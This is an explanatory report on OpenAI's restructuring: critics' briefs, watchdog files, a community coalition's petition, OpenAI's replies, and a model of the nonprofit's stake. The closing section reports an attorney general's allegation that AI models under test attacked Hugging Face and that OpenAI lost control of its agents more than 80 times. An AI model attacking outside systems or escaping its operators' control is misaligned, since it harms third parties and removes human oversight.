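On 11 April 2025, six days before the first "Not For Private Gain" letter, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the same judge for permission to file their own brief. Lawrence Lessig, who also signed that letter, represented them. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that most of them had worked on safety, alignment or policy. The group included Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, who also signed the letter, and the researchers Richard Ngo, William Saunders and Steven Adler.

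The former employees, who had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, could describe what the company had told its own staff, while Encode had worked from public documents. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, they said OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit staff, especially people worried about AI safety. Some recruits had reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit to keep the company honest. The former employees also thought the restructuring would reverse the incentive behind the stop-and-assist commitment, because shareholders would want OpenAI to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety" if a rival got close to AGI.

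OpenAI told the court that month that it needed conventional equity to compete for staff, which was one of its main arguments for the restructuring. This testimony complicates that argument, because the former employees had seen OpenAI's unusual structure attract people whom competitors also wanted. Both can be true, since an engineer comparing pay packages and a safety researcher comparing employers may want different things. But the group was small and had chosen to speak against the company, so we can't tell from their testimony how common their reasons were.

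One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration with personal allegations about Altman over agreements that required departing staff to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. Markov said that Altman had denied knowing about this, and that documents with Altman's signature later emerged. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees, and said OpenAI had used the Charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff.

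Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for caution. But he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also wrote that the brief had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. It said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", that the mission would stay the same, and that it was adopting the structure Anthropic and xAI already used. None of this addressed the former employees' complaint. They had predicted that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear, and unlike OpenAI, neither Anthropic nor xAI began as a charity.

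The judge refused the brief in a footnote when she ruled on motions to dismiss parts of the case. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". She had accepted Encode's brief, which made much the same argument with less first-hand knowledge, probably because the lawsuit was at a different stage. Encode filed when she was considering an injunction and had to weigh the public interest. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would add up to a legal case, so new testimony is of little use. The refusal was therefore not a finding that the former employees were wrong, and the attorneys general could still consider what they had said.

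### The "OpenAI Files"

Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* on 18 June 2025, six weeks after OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would keep "control". The website gathers evidence about the company from more than 200 sources and sorts the groups' concerns into four areas: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, safety and transparency, and directors' conflicts of interest.

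Much of the material had already been published, as Fortune (2025) noted. In The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, called the Files "an archival project" and said readers should draw their own conclusions. But in *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Sacha Haworth, director of The Tech Oversight Project, which co-published the Files, stated as fact that Altman had lied repeatedly to board members and engaged in self-dealing.

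The most solid evidence in the "OpenAI Files" comes from OpenAI's own documents. The collection compares the company's 2019 promise to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors" with its December 2024 plan to "balance" the two, so readers can see the change without relying on anonymous sources. It also cites OpenAI's admission that investors had made their funding conditional on a new structure.

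The exit agreements are nearly as well documented. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing staff could lose equity worth millions of dollars if they refused to sign, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Altman signed company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take the equity back. His signature proves that he approved the documents, but not that he had read the clause or remembered it when he denied knowing about it, which is the harder part of Markov's accusation to prove.

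The evidence about Altman's character is the most contested. The "OpenAI Files" quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, who both doubted that he should lead the company to AGI. These quotations came from press reports, and they show that senior colleagues distrusted Altman but do not prove that the distrust was justified. The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's brief 2023 dismissal and found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. After the investigation, OpenAI's directors wrote in 2024 that they had found him "highly forthcoming". In Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever later testified under oath about a 52-page memo he had written to the board, which alleged a consistent pattern of lying by Altman. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also gave evidence for the trial.

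For a review of a charity's board, the section on conflicts of interest matters more. OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no OpenAI equity, and the compilers objected that this ignored stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures* covered the ties attributed to three directors:

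- Bret Taylor, the board's chair, co-founded Sierra, a startup that sells AI customer-service agents.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi runs Global Infrastructure Partners, which invests in energy and data centres.
- Altman had investments in companies that worked with OpenAI, including Retro Biosciences and Rewind AI.

The "OpenAI Files" found no announcement that any director had recused themselves from the restructuring decision, but a board can handle recusals privately. The ties are also indirect. Taylor's startup might benefit if OpenAI prospers, but it would not obviously gain from removing the profit cap.

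Still, an attorney general does not need proof of a corrupt vote to start asking questions. Courts give less deference to directors' decisions in which they had a personal stake, so an investigator can use a list of possible stakes to decide whose finances and which board minutes to request. The attorneys general had the power to obtain those records, which the compilers lacked. On 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) told Altman that it was investigating conflicts of interest when nonprofits' money goes into startups. It wanted to know whether such investments inflate the value of companies in which an executive or director holds an interest.

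The two groups asked OpenAI to keep the profit cap, put the mission first and accept stronger oversight. Johnston described the nonprofit's duty as "a legal obligation to every reader of this report". That is a fair summary in moral terms, though an ordinary reader could not have enforced the duty in court. OpenAI declined to comment on the report.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI responded to some of its critics through the lawsuit. In 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed documents from Encode, the Midas Project and several other nonprofits. They asked about the groups' funding and any links to Musk, but also requested communications about the restructuring. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made his subpoena public in October 2025, shortly before the attorneys general finished their review.

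Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode's decision to support Musk in court had raised legitimate questions about who was behind the criticism. Calvin and Johnston replied that Musk did not fund their organisations. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Johnston objected that the demand covered practically everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and former employees.

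Both groups had already addressed their independence. Encode had told the court that only it and its lawyers had paid for its brief, but this did not cover its general funding, so OpenAI had some reason to ask. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project had gone further, stating on their website that they had received no support of any kind from Musk, xAI or any other OpenAI competitor. Kwon's explanation also fits Encode, which had filed a brief on Musk's side, much better than it fits the Midas Project, which had published a report. Finding out whether Musk funded a small nonprofit does not require a list of the journalists it has talked to.

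## The community coalition's petition on assets, independence and public input

Few of the organisations that petitioned Bonta about OpenAI work mainly on AI. The San Francisco Foundation, a community grantmaker, and the nonprofit LatinoProsperity led the coalition, which took the name EyesOnOpenAI later in 2025. Twenty-seven foundations and nonprofits signed its first letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), on 29 January 2025. Some were large private foundations, and others were local groups that work on housing or civil rights. By 9 April, when the coalition filed a formal petition, it had about 60 members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). Unions representing Teamsters, grocery workers and home care workers had joined by then.

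In January the coalition asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI and go to court to stop the restructuring until the charity's assets had an independent valuation and a governing body free of "profit-seeking imperatives or incentives".

The coalition did not trust the nonprofit's existing board with those assets, and gave its reasons in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff, research and computing resources from the charity to the capped-profit company. The petitioners thought this was lawful only because the charity's board controlled the new company. But when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff and investors with large financial stakes quickly forced his return, and the directors who had opposed him left. The petitioners concluded that the board's control was mostly nominal, so preserving it would not protect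 the charity's property.

They asked Bonta to investigate, with forensic accounting, and then to sue. The lawsuit was meant to secure:

- a halt to the restructuring until he had resolved all concerns about the charity's assets, control and purpose
- a full accounting of everything the charity had received, spent, invested and developed
- a valuation of at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk's group had bid, which had to include the value of the charity's right to control OpenAI
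- the transfer of all the charity's assets to new or existing charities that were fully independent of OpenAI and had strong boards of their own

The "Not For Private Gain" signatories thought control of OpenAI could not be priced, but the coalition wanted Bonta to set a dollar value on it. The petitioners did not explain whether the new charities would take over the right to run OpenAI or receive money in its place. Taking over that right would put a new board in charge of a leading AI company, while accepting money instead would leave no charity in charge of it.

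The petitioners also did not name the charities that would receive the assets. Their request would have allowed a signatory to receive some of them, although it required recipients to have the skills and track record to advance OpenAI's charitable purpose. California courts enforce that kind of limit. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 case the petitioners cited, a court ruled that a charity set up to run a hospital could not spend its assets on medical clinics, even if the clinics were desirable. The coalition used the case to attack OpenAI's 2020 decision to drop open-source technology from its statement of purpose. But the same rule would make it hard for a new foundation to spend OpenAI's money on housing or general health care.

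### The health insurers of the 1990s

The coalition's model was a set of deals with health insurers. In January 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit, moved most of its managed care business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint. Under pressure from the attorney general and the state's health plan regulator, Blue Cross agreed to fund two independent foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with stock and cash worth more than $3 billion. Health Net, another large insurer, had to establish the California Wellness Foundation when it became a for-profit company. The San Francisco Foundation and its co-signatories said such deals in California and other states had created more than 60 foundations, which started with about $10 billion in total.

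Blue Cross is a close parallel because, like OpenAI, it began by putting its business into a for-profit subsidiary. Regulators still insisted that the value go to charities Blue Cross did not run. The California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, which signed the January letter and the petition, were recommending the remedy that had created them. Their history gave them good reason to know that it could work, but it also meant they were not neutral.

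In 1996 California's legislature passed AB 3101, which requires public input, an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, and the attorney general's written consent before such conversions can proceed in health care. The law does not cover OpenAI, which is not a health care organization, so the coalition had to ask Bonta to adopt similar protections voluntarily.

The coalition asked for much less on public input than on money. In January it requested a meeting with Bonta for its own members. The petition did not demand a public hearing, a comment period or a seat for community representatives on any board. The petitioners often invoked the public's interest in OpenAI's assets, but under their plan the attorney general and independent directors would make decisions for the public's benefit. The omission is surprising because the coalition had praised a law that requires public input.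 Its members may have assumed that hearings would follow, or thought that 60 civic groups could speak for the public.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's lawyers answered on 15 May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), ten days after the company promised that the nonprofit would keep "control". They wrote that the restructuring was "not a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind", and that the petitioners wanted to stop a plan OpenAI was no longer considering. This was partly fair, because the petitioners had been attacking the December plan, OpenAI had since withdrawn the part they objected to most, and the nonprofit itself was going to remain a nonprofit.

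But the lawyers also wrote that the nonprofit would "exchange its current economic interests" for shares in the PBC. A charity that swaps one asset for another needs to know what both are worth, even if control doesn't change. OpenAI had accepted this principle in 2019, when, according to its lawyers, the board obtained an independent valuation before transferring assets to the capped-profit company in return for a capped stake. The lawyers dismissed the coalition's demand for a valuation because it assumed a change of control. That reason applies to the price of control, but not to the price of the profit rights the nonprofit was giving up.

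They had a stronger case against the $97.4 billion minimum. They called Musk's bid a sham, and Musk's own lawyers had offered to drop it if OpenAI abandoned its plan. A rival's tactical offer is weak evidence of what the charity's assets are worth, though it did put a public number on them.

OpenAI's lawyers were right that the conversion law covers only nonprofits that operate or control a health facility, but they went too far in claiming that the 1990s actions cited as precedents had relied on that law. According to the coalition, the legislature passed it in response to cases like Blue Cross, so regulators could hardly have needed it to start pressuring Blue Cross. Bonta's general authority over charitable assets applies to any charity, but his predecessor also had the help of a health plan regulator, and no agency had similar power over AI companies.

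OpenAI also pointed to its efforts to consult. On 15 April, six days after the petition, it had named the members of a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work, including the labor leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who used to run the California Endowment. The commission had asked many organisations for ideas, and OpenAI's lawyers noted that it had contacted every petitioner. But it asked how the nonprofit could help in areas such as health, education and public services, not about the petitioners' main concerns, which were who should control OpenAI and what the nonprofit should receive in the restructuring.

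The petitioners also argued that California law had required OpenAI to report its 2019 transfer of assets to the attorney general. OpenAI replied that it had reported the transfer, citing a filing from 30 November 2020. That was about 20 months after OpenAI announced the new structure, which would have been too late for an attorney general who wanted to object beforehand.

OpenAI's lawyers cited the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser, to show that a charity can properly own a business. The example supports that general point, but the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its subsidiary. Outside investors and staff have claims on most of OpenAI's profits, so how those profits are divided matters.

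### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

While the December plan was still under discussion, the nonprofit's stake was rumoured to be worth $30 billion. When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit received 26% of the PBC, worth $130 billion at a company valuation of $500 billion. Much of that increase came from OpenAI's growth. At the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, the rumoured $30 billion would have been 19% of the company, and a 26% stake would have been worth about $41 billion. If the rumour assumed the early 2025 valuation of $300 billion, the offer was only 10%, and the increase to 26% was much larger.

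The nonprofit's final stake was worth more than the coalition's $97.4 billion minimum. But that minimum was 32% of OpenAI's value when the coalition filed its petition, a larger share than the nonprofit got. The $97.4 billion bid from Musk's group was also for control of OpenAI, though, and the nonprofit kept some of that control. The coalition sometimes used a much higher number. The San Francisco Foundation's press release *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* put the charitable assets at "up to $300 billion", which was the value of the whole company, including the shares of Microsoft, other investors and staff.

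None of these figures compares the new stake with what the nonprofit had before, which was the right to everything above the profit cap. A simple model helps. Let *V* be all the money OpenAI ever pays to its owners, and let *C* be the most that investors and employees could have received under their caps. Under the old structure the nonprofit would get *V − C*, or nothing if *V* is smaller than *C*. Under the new one it gets 0.26*V*. The old right is worth more when

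*V − C* > 0.26*V*, which means *V* > *C*/0.74, or about 1.35*C*.

Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion, a number chosen only for illustration:

| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's money under the old right | Nonprofit's money with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
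| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

So the restructuring helps the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success and hurts it if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable. The founders designed the cap with the second case in mind.

The model leaves out the nonprofit's separate capped stake, any future dilution of its shares, and the warrant. It also doesn't discount later payments, which favours the old right because the nonprofit would have waited longest for that money. If the number of shares stayed the same, the tenfold price rise that triggers the warrant would value the company at about $5 trillion. In the table's last row, the warrant would have to bring in another $2.7 trillion, or 54% of everything paid out, to match the old right.

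OpenAI never published the caps on its investors' profits, so the San Francisco Foundation and the other petitioners had to piece together the terms from press reports. Microsoft would reportedly take 75% of profits until it recovered its $13 billion investment, then 49% up to a cap of apparently $92 billion. The nonprofit would receive only 2% in the meantime. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, which the petitioners called "preposterously high" and possibly "entirely theoretical".

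That criticism weakens the coalition's own argument that the nonprofit received too little. If OpenAI was never likely to reach the caps, the right to everything above them was worth little, and a 26% stake was a generous exchange. The petitioners could answer that the 2019 terms were unfair, and they did ask Bonta to examine how OpenAI had negotiated them. But their claim that the nonprofit gave up something enormous in 2025 still depends on whether OpenAI could plausibly have reached the caps.

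In August 2025 the coalition and the AI safety advocates signed a joint open letter demanding that OpenAI disclose the terms of the restructuring. They wanted to know whether the profit cap and the legal priority of the mission would survive. They also asked for the company's operating agreement and any estimates of profits above the cap, which would have let outsiders use a real figure instead of a made-up one in their calculations. The two groups could easily share this demand because the coalition needed the information to judge the price and the safety advocates needed it to judge the nonprofit's powers.

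### Calls to reopen the agreements

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had won concessions to "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". This did not satisfy the coalition, which had wanted him to move the assets to an independent charity. The nonprofit's board was now almost identical to the company's. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said, according to LAist.

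The coalition tried again on 6 May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, citing new evidence. This included signs that OpenAI's leaders had judged the company's structure by what they would personally gain, and texts between Altman and Microsoft executives that raised doubts about who had chosen the board. The coalition asked for an independent valuation before any stock market listing, with the nonprofit receiving whatever it was still owed, and a review of whether the nonprofit's governance protected its assets from conflicts of interest.

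These requests were narrower than the petition's, and more practical now that the restructuring was complete. Orson Aguilar, who runs LatinoProsperity, said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. This may be the coalition's best legal argument, because Bonta's promise not to object was conditional on full information. But the coalition would need more than embarrassing texts. It would have to identify something OpenAI should have told Bonta and did not.

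That month it also asked him to investigate a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, as Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. OpenAI signed the $20 billion deal about two months after its agreement with Bonta. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, who sits on the Safety and Security Committee, all owned shares in Cerebras, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which appears to be the coalition's own work. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion in total. OpenAI needs huge numbers of chips, so the contract may have been sensible. To judge it, an investigator would need to know whether the three men took part in the decision and what other suppliers had offered.

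The coalition then asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock market listings, to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its structure to investors, and to delay the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI did. Aguilar and Bracy argued in July that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value, so a court or regulator could still order OpenAI to give it more shares. Jennings's financial adviser probably gave the price some outside scrutiny, but that is not the same as a public appraisal. Aguilar and Bracy also told investors to worry that the nonprofit might put its mission ahead of profit, which sits awkwardly with the coalition's complaint that it was failing to do so.

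OpenAI has since delayed its listing. In September it ruled out going public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By 1 December the expected date was the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in a larger round at $1.4 trillion or more. At $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion before any dilution. The delay gives Bonta more time to order the valuation the coalition wants, but he doesn't appear to have agreed to one.

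On 15 November 2026, the California Attorney General announced a lawsuit against the nonprofit and the PBC over a different issue in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards while testing dangerous models, including those that attacked Hugging Face in July. He said the company had admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and accused it of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material.

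Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not its charity law. The case could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, but it is not the lawsuit the coalition requested in April 2025. It also makes the nonprofit a defendant, and any penalty the nonprofit paid would come out of the assets the coalition asked Bonta to protect.
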